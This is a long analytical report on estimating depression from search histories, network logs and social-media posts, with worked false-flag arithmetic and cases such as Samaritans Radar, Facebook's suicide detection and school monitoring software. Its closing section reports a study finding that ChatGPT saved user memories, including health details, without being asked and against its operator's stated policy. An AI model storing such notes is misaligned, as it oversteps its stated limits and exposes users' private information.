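Studies that try to classify individuals mostly use search histories. People search for things they would not post in public, and they seldom edit their search history for an audience. The best-known work, by a group at the University of Rochester, dates from 2019 and 2020, before general-purpose language models could read a list of queries directly, so its scores show what small research teams could do at that time.

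Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Individual-level Anxiety Detection and Prediction from Longitudinal YouTube and Google Search Engagement*, collected YouTube and Google Search histories from 104 college students, covering 5.7 years on average. They removed names, phone numbers and financial details, and scored the students on the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire. Their features included how varied each student's interests were, how activity spread over the day, and long gaps in activity, which give a fair idea of when someone sleeps. The model separated anxious from non-anxious students with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of flagged people who were anxious with the share of anxious people the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

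Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History*, used records of about two million searches and one million videos from 212 students. They labelled the 99 students who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9 "depressed" and the other 113 "healthy". A student who scored 14 would therefore count as "healthy" despite having moderate symptoms by the usual cut-offs.

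Their method ignored what each topic was about and concentrated on how one topic led to another. A language model converted every search query and video title into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and a clustering program sorted these into ten topics without naming them. The researchers then fitted a Hawkes process to each student's history. This is a model in which every event makes further events more likely for a while, as when one search sets off a string of videos. The rate of new activity in topic *i* at time *t* is

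λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ e^(−βᵢⱼ(t − tₘ))

where the sum runs over all earlier events *m*, each with its own time tₘ and topic *j*. The first term, μᵢ, is the student's background rate for the topic. The number αᵢⱼ is how many events in topic *i* one event in topic *j* sets off on average, and βᵢⱼ sets how fast that influence fades. For each topic, the researchers divided the total influence flowing in by the total flowing out. A high ratio marks a topic where the student tends to end up, and a low one a topic from which the student moves on to others.

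Ten numbers thus represented each student, and a classifier used them to predict who was depressed. On average, it correctly identified 82% of the depressed group and 79% of the rest. Its AUC was 0.81, which means it would score a randomly chosen depressed student above a randomly chosen "healthy" one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The ten numbers contain no search terms and nobody named the topics, so a student would have little basis for disputing the label.

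This is a prediction about individuals, and far stronger than anything in the German data, but there are reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried 600 combinations of settings and reported the best one. They used the same five-fold split to choose the settings and to measure the score, which tends to inflate the score because some combinations will suit those particular students by luck. All the students came from one college, and nearly half counted as depressed, far more than in the general population. The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong.

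The model performed best with data from the six months before the questionnaire. Since the PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks, the model may have detected lasting differences between students more than how they felt at the time.

In *The Relationships of Deteriorating Depression and Anxiety With Longitudinal Behavioral Changes*, Zhang, Zaman and colleagues (2020) compared 49 students in January and May 2020, before and during the pandemic. One student's PHQ-9 score rose by eight points, and after the lockdown their early-morning activity disappeared and a good deal of late-night activity appeared. Another student's score fell by two points, and their late-night activity disappeared. Models built on such shifts explained 68% to 84% of the variation in how much the students' scores changed.

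Those figures are many times higher than the 3% to 10% in Germany, but they come from only 49 students. The researchers used more than a hundred measures per student, most of them counts of different kinds of words. With so many measures and so few students, some will closely match the scores by chance, so the 84% is unlikely to hold in a larger group.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, Loch and Kotov (2025) reviewed the research and found only nine studies that linked individual people's searches to their mental state. Another 46 tracked search trends for whole populations, such as the rise in anxiety-related searches after earthquakes. Those trends cannot be used to infer any one person's mental state. The studies of individuals typically had 100 participants or fewer, but Loch and Kotov think a reliable model would need thousands. They conclude that the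 clinical accuracy of such methods is still unknown.

In one study, researchers compared the searches of people with schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorders with those of healthy volunteers. The timing, frequency and content of the searches differed a year before the patients' first psychiatric admission. The researchers found this difference between groups by looking back from known diagnoses, so it doesn't show that a program could have picked out the patients in advance. But a search company would have held the records throughout that year.

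### Network records without content

Some researchers have tried to detect depression without seeing web addresses. Raghavendra Kotikalapudi, then a master's student at Missouri University of Science and Technology, built a classifier from Cisco NetFlow data. Network equipment uses NetFlow to log which machines each connection linked, when, for how long and how much data passed between them, but not search queries or page text.

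The classifier in Kotikalapudi (2011), *A framework for transparent depression classification*, was right about 74% of the time. That is only slightly better than always answering "not depressed", which would be right about 70% of the time in the related campus study, where about 30% of the 216 students had depressive symptoms. Accuracy rose to about 84% when the classifier also considered how far a student had departed from their own usual pattern. As with the phone screenshots, a long record of one person seems to be more useful than a comparison with strangers, which gives anyone who wants to make such estimates a reason to keep logs for longer.

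Kotikalapudi and the thesis adviser, Sriram Chellappan, presented the idea to the public in a *New York Times* opinion piece, *How Depressives Surf the Web* (Chellappan and Kotikalapudi, 2012). They had screened the 216 volunteers for depression and obtained their internet usage data from the university's IT department. Depression was associated with certain patterns of use, including very heavy use of email. They proposed that monitoring internet use could become part of mental health screening for young people, many of whom never seek help.

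They also defended the method as respectful of privacy, writing that it "didn't mean snooping on what the students were looking at", but conceded in a parenthesis that monitoring students this way would raise privacy concerns. The thesis also calls the approach privacy-preserving.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that this defence misses the point because, if such data can reveal a person's mental health, collecting and analysing it without permission seriously invades their privacy, whether or not anybody reads the content. It added that internet providers can hold similar logs, which customers cannot see but others may analyse and share. It also warned that people may stop using the internet freely if they know software is judging their state of mind. The ACLU doubted that an algorithm could avoid many false alarms, or that a university bureaucracy would treat the people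 the algorithm flagged well.

Chellappan and Kotikalapudi have a fair point about theft, since someone who steals a NetFlow log learns much less than someone who steals the invented woman's browsing history, with its search for sertraline and the route to a counselling service. But their argument for screening depends on the log revealing who is depressed. To the extent that it does, it is health information, and if it doesn't, the university has no good reason to analyse it for this purpose. The weak accuracy shouldn't reassure students either, since a wrong label can lead to an unwelcome phone call as easily as a right one.

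The 216 students had agreed to take part, but a university that ran the software across its whole network would have the same kind of records for everyone who connects to it.

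## Estimating depression from social-media posts, and what a flag means for one person

Browsing and search records show what people looked at, and software has to infer their mood from that. Social-media posts are more direct evidence because they contain what people say about themselves.

### From word counts to language models

De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, built an early classifier from Twitter posts. They paid American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 90 cents each to fill in the CES-D, a 20-question depression questionnaire. The final group was 476 people with public Twitter accounts, and the researchers counted the 171 with high scores as depressed. They then collected a year of each person's posts, about 2.2 million in total. For the depressed group, the year ended on the date the person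 reported becoming depressed, so the classifier had to predict depression from posts written before it began.

The researchers summarized each person's year of posts as 188 numbers. Most were simple measures, such as posts per day, the share sent at night, replies, first-person pronouns, emotion words and names of antidepressants. The depressed group posted 38% less than the others and used first-person pronouns 68% more. They were also most active late in the evening, which fits the German finding about phone use at night. The best classifier labelled about 72% of people correctly, while labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been correct for 64%. Of the people it labelled depressed, 74% were in the depressed group.

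Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used medical records instead of a questionnaire to determine who had depression. They studied 683 patients of an American emergency department who had agreed to share their records and Facebook posts, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, the model reached an AUC of 0.69, which roughly matches how well screening questionnaires agree with medical records. The American study of search histories reached 0.81.

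The researchers included about five patients without depression for every one with it. Eichstaedt pointed out, in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*, that a program could be 85% accurate on such a group by labeling everyone as not depressed, so AUC is more useful here than accuracy. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* gives a slightly higher AUC of 0.72 for the same study and puts the usual threshold for "sufficient" discrimination at 0.70, so the method is about at that threshold.

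*Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression among Facebook users, estimated people's depression scores from their age and gender, their posts, or both. The estimates' correlations with the scores were 0.25 for age and gender, 0.31 for posts, and 0.32 for both. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation explained, about 6% for age and gender and 10% for both. The posts therefore added about four percentage points to what age and gender explained, which is no better than the German browsing data.

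Language models take the surrounding words into account, unlike word counts. Some teams use a small model to convert each post into a list of numbers, then train a classifier on those numbers. Others skip the training and prompt a large general model to fill in a questionnaire for the person.

### What the programs achieve on Reddit histories

Many recent results come from eRisk, a research competition that has run every year since 2017. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with 909 Reddit users, 102 of them in the depression group. A server released each user's discussions one thread at a time, including other people's comments. After each thread, each competing program had to either raise an alert, which it could not withdraw, or wait for more.

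The best run found 94% of the depressed users, and 77% of its alerts were right, for an F1 score of 0.85. It typically raised a correct alert after eight threads. But eight of the 50 runs flagged practically everyone, so only 11% of their alerts were right, which is the share of depressed users in the data.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) reports that the best team in the task reached an F1 of 0.83 on 523 users. Chiu's entry, which was deliberately lightweight, scored up to 0.73. It took 86 minutes to process all 523 users, with up to 500 threads each, and half of its correct alerts came within about the first eight threads. Screening a large group of strangers this way therefore takes little computing power and not much of each person's history.

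Estimating the severity of someone's depression is harder. *Words Are the Voice of the Mind* used language models to fill in the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions and a maximum score of 63, from Reddit histories used in earlier eRisk competitions. The total score places a person in one of four bands: minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The best version chose the right band for 40% of users in the 2020 data and 52% in the 2021 data. An older method that relied on manually annotated posts was right for 50% and 51%, so the main benefit of the language models is avoiding manual annotation.

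The models' total scores were often well off. eRisk subtracts the size of the error from 63 and divides the result by 63, a formula set out in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026), so perfect estimates would score 100%. The best versions scored about 84% in both years, which means that their estimates missed by ten points on average. The whole moderate band covers only nine points.

A stronger model does not guarantee a better estimate. GPT-5.2 chose the right band for only 16% of the 2021 users with an earlier method, which answered the questions directly from retrieved posts. The new method does better partly because the model first writes a profile of the user. Leaving the profile out cut the 2020 result from 40% to 29%. With the profile, a model small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card got 36% and 45% right, so someone could score a person's post history without access to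 a large company's system. The researchers acknowledge that the profile is itself a new sensitive record.

### Where the labels come from

All these scores measure how well predictions match labels, and each of the several methods researchers use to label people puts some of them in the wrong group.

The easiest way to find people with depression on social media is to search for posts that announce a diagnosis. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* gives the example "I was diagnosed with depression today", a phrase that earlier researchers had searched for. This can produce a large group quickly, but it selects people who are willing to talk about their illness in public. People who are ill but don't post about it may end up in the comparison group, and a few of those who announce a diagnosis may be joking or mistaken.

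*CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from 116 users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 117 who were labelled as not depressed. Four researchers with expertise in psychology marked passages related to depression without seeing these labels. They marked 555 passages about medication, doctors and diagnoses in the depressed group and two in the other group. A classifier trained on such data could score very well just by detecting mentions of treatment, and would then miss people who have never seen a doctor, whom early detection is supposed to help. The researchers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They revised their guidelines while marking and reported no agreement score, so it is hard to know how often a second team would have reached the same labels.

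Other researchers label people as depressed if they belong to a depression forum. But such forums also attract partners, parents and people who have recovered. Chiu found that these kinds of writers cause errors even when forum membership is not the label. Of the 159 users without depression in a validation set, nine received very high scores throughout because they wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. When Chiu tried keeping only the posts that resembled symptoms on the Beck inventory, the errors doubled. The filter made the empathetic users look more depressed and removed the ordinary posts that revealed some depressed users' condition.

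Labelling people by questionnaire avoids relying on what they say in public, but it covers only those who agree to take part. Of the 1,583 people who completed De Choudhury and colleagues' survey, only about 40% shared their Twitter accounts. The researchers removed anyone who finished in under two minutes and used a second depression questionnaire to catch careless answers. They wrote that all 476 people in the final group reported a recent diagnosis of depression, yet they used the 305 with lower scores as the comparison group. If that description is right, the classifier was partly separating people who were still depressed from people who had improved.

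Clinical records contain a professional's judgement, but only for people who have seen one. By the estimate cited earlier, doctors identify only about half of patients with major depression, so some of Eichstaedt and colleagues' comparison patients were probably depressed too. Some of the model's flags that were counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

A few researchers avoid the problem by simulating patients. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) built 12 simulated patients with set depression scores and asked language models which of two was more depressed. The models chose correctly in 76% to 86% of pairs. The labels are certain only because the designers wrote the symptoms into the characters, and real people may not show theirs.

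### Why a high score may not carry over to ordinary users

The people in these datasets post a lot. Depressed users in the 2025 eRisk data took part in an average of about 398 threads each, and the Weibo researchers required at least 60 posts per person. *Words Are the Voice of the Mind* also states that its method needs a long posting history. These results give little idea of how well a program would work for the many people who post only a couple of holiday photographs a year.

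The signs of depression can also reverse from one dataset to another. On Twitter in 2013, the depressed group posted 38% less than the others. In Chiu's Reddit data, depressed users had typically written about 2.6 times as much text as the others at every stage. Both findings may be right, since people who withdraw from one platform may still write at length on another, and the researchers chose their groups differently. But Chiu's classifier uses the number of words and posts as inputs. If someone applied it to Twitter users like those of 2013, it might treat a fall in posting as a sign of good health.

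Chiu's system trained on data from the 2025 competition and was tested on new users in 2026, which is a mild test of transfer. The main version found 85% of depressed users in validation but 65% in the competition, while the share of its alerts that were right rose from 52% to 80%. The combined error score, which also penalises late alerts, rose from 0.027 to 0.07. Chiu attributes these changes to the larger test group and to differences between the two years' data. Both datasets came from Reddit and the same organisers, so moving to another platform, or to people who rarely discuss their feelings online, should be harder.

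Chen and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the field as a whole. They say its continuing problems include small or unbalanced datasets and uncertainty about how well findings generalise, and that norms about self-disclosure vary between communities.

### Differences by race

In 2024, Rai and colleagues reported that models could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White Americans in their sample but not from those of Black Americans. Frequent use of "I", one of the best-known markers of depression since the early word-count studies, was associated with depression only in the White group. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* summarises the work as showing that the models performed poorly for Black users.

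Rai and colleagues' main explanation was that depression may not show in the language of Black people. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, accepts the result but disputes this explanation. Facebook is very public, many adults still regard mental illness as taboo, and Black people who disclose it may also face racism, so they might keep feelings of depression for more private settings. De Freitas adds that a single post gives a model little context.

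De Freitas's explanation is plausible but needs to be tested on private conversations. If it is right, programs that read private messages could reveal much more about Black users than programs that read public posts, so the weak result on Facebook would not mean that other data reveal as little. The finding also needs replication because it comes from one sample on one platform. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, published in 2026, still describes the evidence as emerging.

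Whatever the cause, if a company trains a model mostly on White users and reports only its overall accuracy, that figure can hide how poorly the model works for another group. The software would still score every Black user, with no sign that those scores are less reliable.

### How many flags are right

Even a model that works equally well for everyone will produce many wrong flags if depression is uncommon among the people it scores. Suppose a company runs a model on the posts of 10,000 adults, and 5.7% of them are depressed, the World Health Organization's estimate for adults worldwide. Then 570 are depressed and 9,430 are not.

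We also need the model's sensitivity, which is the share of depressed people it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of everyone else it correctly does not flag. This example uses 75% and 80%, which are illustrative but close to the 82% and 79% from the American study of search histories.

The model flags 75% of the 570 depressed people, which is about 428. It also flags 20% of the 9,430 others, which is 1,886. Of the 2,314 people with a flag, about 18% are depressed. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the general formula is

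PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A flagged person is still more likely to be depressed than someone picked at random from the whole group, with a chance of about 18% compared with 5.7%. Among the 7,686 people without a flag, about 142, or just under 2%, are depressed.

Now suppose the same model scores 10,000 patients at a clinic where half the people are depressed. It correctly flags 3,750 and wrongly flags 1,000, so 79% of its flags are right. A flag in the clinic is over four times as likely to be correct. The study of search histories was more like the clinic, since nearly half of its students counted as depressed.

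The table adds two cases based on published results. The Facebook study's AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 64% each, assuming bell-shaped scores and a cut-off that gives both kinds of error equal weight. The best eRisk run of 2025 had a sensitivity of 94%, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of users without depression.

| Case (10,000 people) | Depressed | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
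|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model, general population | 570 | 428 | 1,886 | 18% |
| Illustrative model, clinic | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,000 | 79% |
| Accuracy of the Facebook study, general population | 570 | 365 | 3,395 | 10% |
| Best eRisk run of 2025, general population | 570 | 536 | 339 | 61% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since it applies a result from heavy Reddit users to everybody. It does show that the 18% isn't fixed, because much better models would produce far fewer false flags even at a low base rate.

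The operator can also reduce false flags by setting a higher cut-off, but will then miss more people who are ill. Where to set it depends on how bad each mistake is. eRisk's error measure, which Chiu trained the alert system to minimise, gives a penalty of 1 for missing a depressed user and about 0.13 for flagging somebody wrongly, so a miss counts nearly eight times as much. That weighting is reasonable if the flag leads to a kind message from a nurse, but it's much harder to defend when the person flagged has no idea that anyone is screening them.

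Software that runs all the time also has more chances to be wrong than a questionnaire filled in once a year. If the illustrative model scored people every week and its errors were independent, 59% of people without depression would get at least one false flag within four weeks. Real errors are not independent, because the same habits trigger them each time. The percentage would therefore be lower, but some people, such as the woman on night shifts, might get a false flag every week.

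### Why weak accuracy does not remove the privacy problem

A model can still be revealing even if four out of five of its flags are wrong. Anyone it flags could reply that the flag is probably a mistake, but that defence depends on the recipient knowing the error rate and caring about it.

The 428 depressed people in the example have still lost some privacy. Some of them have told nobody, and now a company has put them on a short list on which depression is three times as common as in the general population. That is accurate enough for uses where mistakes cost the company almost nothing, such as choosing whom to show an advertisement. The recipient may also hold other records about the same person. A flag that has an 18% chance of being right on its own is no longer a weak guess when combined with a search for the side effects of sertraline.

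A correct estimate can also come before the person knows what is wrong. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness*, programs distinguished psychiatric patients from healthy volunteers by their Facebook activity more than a year before the patients' first hospitalisation, much as researchers had found with search histories. Posts can also help predict conditions other than depression. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, researchers studied 999 patients who had consented to link their posts to their medical records. For 18 of 21 groups of diseases, including diabetes, adding the Facebook posts improved on predictions from demographics alone. A company that collects posts to estimate mood could use the same text to look for these other conditions.

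The 1,886 people who were wrongly flagged have a different complaint, because the company holds a false statement about their health rather than a secret it discovered. They can face the stigma of depression without having the illness, and some were flagged because they comforted a friend online. The law and ordinary usage may treat this as a matter of accuracy more than of privacy. But the company still made the false label from their personal writing, for a purpose they didn't know about, as it did for the people it flagged correctly.

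A better model would not solve the problem, because it would falsely label fewer people but expose more people who are depressed. Compared with the illustrative model, one as good as the best eRisk run would falsely label about 1,550 fewer people and expose about 110 more who are depressed. A perfect model would label nobody falsely and would identify all 570 people with depression. That would be a clear improvement for patients who have asked a clinic for help, but for people who never agreed to the analysis, it would be the greatest loss of privacy the method could cause.

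Researchers who analyse social-media text have paid fairly little attention to privacy. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, reviewed 203 papers in this field, including work on detecting emotions, and found that only 12 described explicit anonymisation methods. They note that removing names would not be enough, because the slang, spelling and style left in the text can help someone identify the writer.

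## Who uses the estimates and what can follow

When software labels someone "probably depressed", the consequences depend mostly on who receives the label. Systems meant to prevent suicide have the fullest public record, because their operators announced them and regulators and journalists then looked into them.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases that might indicate distress. When it found some, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and a question about whether they were worried, without notifying the person who wrote the tweet. Subscribers who said yes received guidance on offering support.

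The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's cry for help. It had spent a year developing the project with academic linguists, and it assured readers on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue".

Many Twitter users with mental health problems disagreed. They objected that nobody had asked the people being monitored, and that a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend and learn when a target was at their lowest. They also expected people to start censoring their tweets, which would damage a place where many found support. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

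The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote to Samaritans that December. *ICO* (2015), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reproduces the letter in full. Samaritans had argued that it was not responsible for any personal data. The ICO disagreed, since the charity had designed and promoted a service that stored Twitter IDs, flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person followed. Radar was meant to find people who might be suicidal, so some flagged tweets very probably contained information about mental health, which the law protects more strictly.

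The charity also argued that the tweets' authors had made them public. The ICO answered that people read a tweet differently when it arrives in an alert from a respected suicide-prevention charity, and that some of the authors were not in distress. Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and the ICO questioned whether a system that was so often wrong could treat people fairly.

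The letter concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. The blog post's headline, that the app failed to comply, is a little stronger. The ICO knew of no complaint showing that anyone had come to harm during the short time the app was available.

### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook, now part of Meta, has run a much larger system since 2017. Its software looks for posts and live videos that suggest someone may be thinking of suicide, using signals such as particular phrases and worried comments from other users, according to Meta's *Suicide prevention*. Staff then review each case. If the person seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, staff may ask the emergency services to visit the person (a "wellness check" in the US). Posts that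 friends report go through the same review.

The software therefore estimates immediate danger, a narrower task than estimating whether someone has depression. Meta says it does not intend the algorithms to diagnose any condition.

The company has published counts of these visits but little about their results. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 wellness checks prompted by the software in one month, and Facebook (2018) gave a total of over 1,000 by that September. Meta (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year. That figure appears to include referrals for posts that users reported as well as those the software found, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. None of the figures measures how many of these people were in danger or what happened during the visits.

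The system has been more limited in Europe. Facebook left the EU out of the 2017 expansion. From November 2020 it used the software there to make posts about suicide less visible and to delete those that clearly broke its rules, but it could not send them to staff for review. In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram, attributed this to continuing discussions with regulators and governments. In April 2022 he added that British posts now went to reviewers, who could contact the emergency services, and that the company hoped for similar progress in the EU.

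Meta currently says only that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries". In an assessment of its risks in the EU, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Meta wrote that legal restrictions prevented it from proactively detecting such content in Facebook groups. Instagram now notifies parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time, and Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms* reports that this feature has reached the EU. A parent in France could therefore learn about a teenager's searches even where Meta's reviewers may not see the teenager's posts.

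### Schools that scan students' writing and searches

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten American secondary school teachers said their school used software to monitor students online. Gaggle, one of the larger suppliers, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

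Gaggle's software scans what students write and search for on school laptops, day and night. It also scans their activity on their own devices when they are logged in to a school account. When it detects possible signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. In an emergency, the reviewers phone the school, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the student.

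In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring triggered alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly a tenth of the school district's enrolment, in the year to October 2024. The district was paying $328,036 for three years of monitoring, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor.

The reporters had asked the district what kind of content set off alerts, and it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents with the names left in. Students had written about depression, suicide, addiction and eating disorders in essays, poems and role-play with chatbots. The documents were screenshots that Gaggle had saved, and anyone with a link could open them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert on their phone late at night can respond quickly.

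Monitoring made this leak worse than an ordinary one because the software had picked out the students' most private files and saved them together. Those files would otherwise have been scattered among years of homework.

Suppliers rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, but the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, kept its own records. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

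More than a third of the alerts therefore seemed to deserve some attention, which is better than the 18% in the worked example of a model scoring the general population. But the two figures measure different things, because the officials judged whether an alert was worth following up. An alert about a student who turns out to be safe after a conversation may still count as useful.

Current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, claiming that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. The district then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change, and argued that the switch should end the case. In April 2026 a federal judge let the constitutional claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests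 from plaintiffs*. The judge dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated, since the district no longer monitors them. The district must also pay the plaintiffs about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for breaking the state's open records law, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. Neither ruling decides whether the monitoring is constitutional.

Schools and suppliers say that the software saves lives. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) reports 1,088 lives saved in the 2024–25 school year, when the company made 26,855 emergency phone calls. Outsiders cannot easily check the number of lives saved, because it depends on what each student would have done without the call.

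There is better evidence that the software sometimes finds students whom nobody else had noticed. School staff and healthcare providers told researchers at RAND, an American research institute, about students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed, according to K-12 Dive. In another case, a middle school student near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, wrote messages for the software to find, knowing that a member of staff would read them. But RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks overall, and one of its researchers told the reporters that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

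*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 US counties where schools had steadily used Beacon, a rival product, with those in 1,236 other counties to estimate its effect on deaths. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjusting for demographics and region.

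That would be a very large effect for one piece of software. The researchers say the study provides only limited evidence of causation. Schools that bought Beacon may also have hired counsellors or started other prevention programmes at the same time, and their effects would then look like the software's. Youth suicides are also rare enough that rates in 65 counties can change a good deal by chance. The finding is a reason to run a better study, perhaps one in which districts start using the software at randomly chosen dates.

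### Advertisers and data brokers

Advertisers don't need to estimate whether someone is depressed if a website shares what that person has been reading. In 2019 the campaign group Privacy International tested 136 popular web pages about depression in France, Germany and the UK for its report *Your Mental Health for Sale*. About 98% loaded content from another company's server, and about three-quarters contained third-party trackers used for marketing. Some online depression tests also passed visitors' answers or results to other companies. The hypothetical woman's PHQ-9 score of 14 could therefore reach other companies without any browser extension.

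The test showed that the data left the page, but not what the recipients did with it. A tracker's owner might use a visit to a depression page to choose advertisements, only count the visit, or never look at the data.

Data brokers collect information about people with whom they have no direct relationship and sell it. Avast's subsidiary sold records of page visits, which a buyer would still have had to interpret. Datamasters, a small Texas company, sold lists of people already sorted by health condition. California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) reproduces part of the company's price list, with the number of people it could reach by each method:

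| Category | Postal addresses | Phone numbers | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ailments | 13,537,899 | 6,454,306 | 2,947,445 |
| Bladder control | 857,449 | 412,623 | 181,273 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 435,245 | 247,113 | 86,758 |
| Addiction | 133,142 | 72,579 | 51,282 |
| Tobacco | 97,573 | 53,767 | 37,741 |

Addiction is the entry closest to mental health, and the layout suggests that most people in it were tobacco users. The order includes only part of the alphabetical list, ending at blindness, so it doesn't show whether Datamasters also sold a list of people with depression.

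The lists started at $40 per thousand names with a minimum order of 5,000, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so the smallest order cost about $200. A buyer could also get unlimited use of a national database of 219 million people, with 350 fields of information on each, for $9,500.

The order does not explain how Datamasters' suppliers knew who had which condition. People may have reported their conditions in surveys, or someone may have inferred them from purchases. The company also advertised 3,370 "predictor models" for guessing future purchases, including a group based on health purchases, so at least some of what it sold was inferred. People on these lists had little chance to correct a mistake, since few would have known the company existed.

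California fined Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker, not for selling the lists, which the company admitted doing. The fine works out at $200 for each of the 225 days it was late. The agency announced the case on 8 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The company had first told investigators that it did no business in California, although its website offered a file describing the records of more than 200,000 students there. It must now delete any data it holds on Californians and stop selling such data, but the order doesn't prevent it from selling lists of people in other states who have Alzheimer's disease.

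### Employers and insurers

People often fear that an employer or insurer will learn about their mental health, and both would have a financial reason to find out. An employer might avoid hiring someone who seems likely to need sick leave, and an insurer might charge them more. Employers can log traffic on their own networks, and brokers sell lists of people by health condition. But none of the systems described above was built for an employer or insurer, and the fact that companies could make such estimates is not evidence that they do.

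In one documented dispute, an insurer looked at social media without any special software. In 2009 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that Manulife had stopped paying benefits to a Quebec woman on long-term sick leave for depression. She said the company had told her that Facebook photographs, including some from a beach holiday, showed that she could work. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of information on a site like Facebook.

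The insurer was accused of wrongly inferring good health, whereas people usually worry about being identified as ill. Depressed people can smile in photographs, and the claimant's doctor had reportedly encouraged her to go out and enjoy herself. Software that looked for cheerful posts could make the same mistake about thousands of claimants at once.

### AI assistants

People tell AI assistants about their moods directly, so an assistant may not need to infer much. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves short notes about a user and consults them in later conversations. Eighty people used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated their chat histories. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the participants.

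ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memory entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few that were phrased differently. OpenAI's stated policy is not to store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks, but 35% of participants had health information in memory.

The researchers classed 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning they described the user's state of mind. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a wish or preference, such as wanting to make changes in life. Only 14% of them recorded an emotion, which is about 7% of all entries. One of these described the user as feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family. Another entry described a fear of failure over career decisions.

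Another language model, GPT-4o, did most of this sorting. Its sorting matched the researchers' on 93% of a sample for the psychological categories but only 74% for the legal ones, so the figure for health information is less certain.

GPT-4o judged that 77% of the entries ChatGPT saved restated or summarised the user's own words, 14% followed logically from them, and 9% had weak or no support. In one case a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Similarly, if a user asked about antidepressants for a friend, ChatGPT could save a note about the user's own health.

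Even an accurate note can cause a privacy problem. Someone may mention feeling lonely one bad evening and forget it, while the note remains and affects later answers. Users can review and delete these notes, but only if they know the notes exist. The study did not look at whether anyone besides OpenAI and the user saw them.

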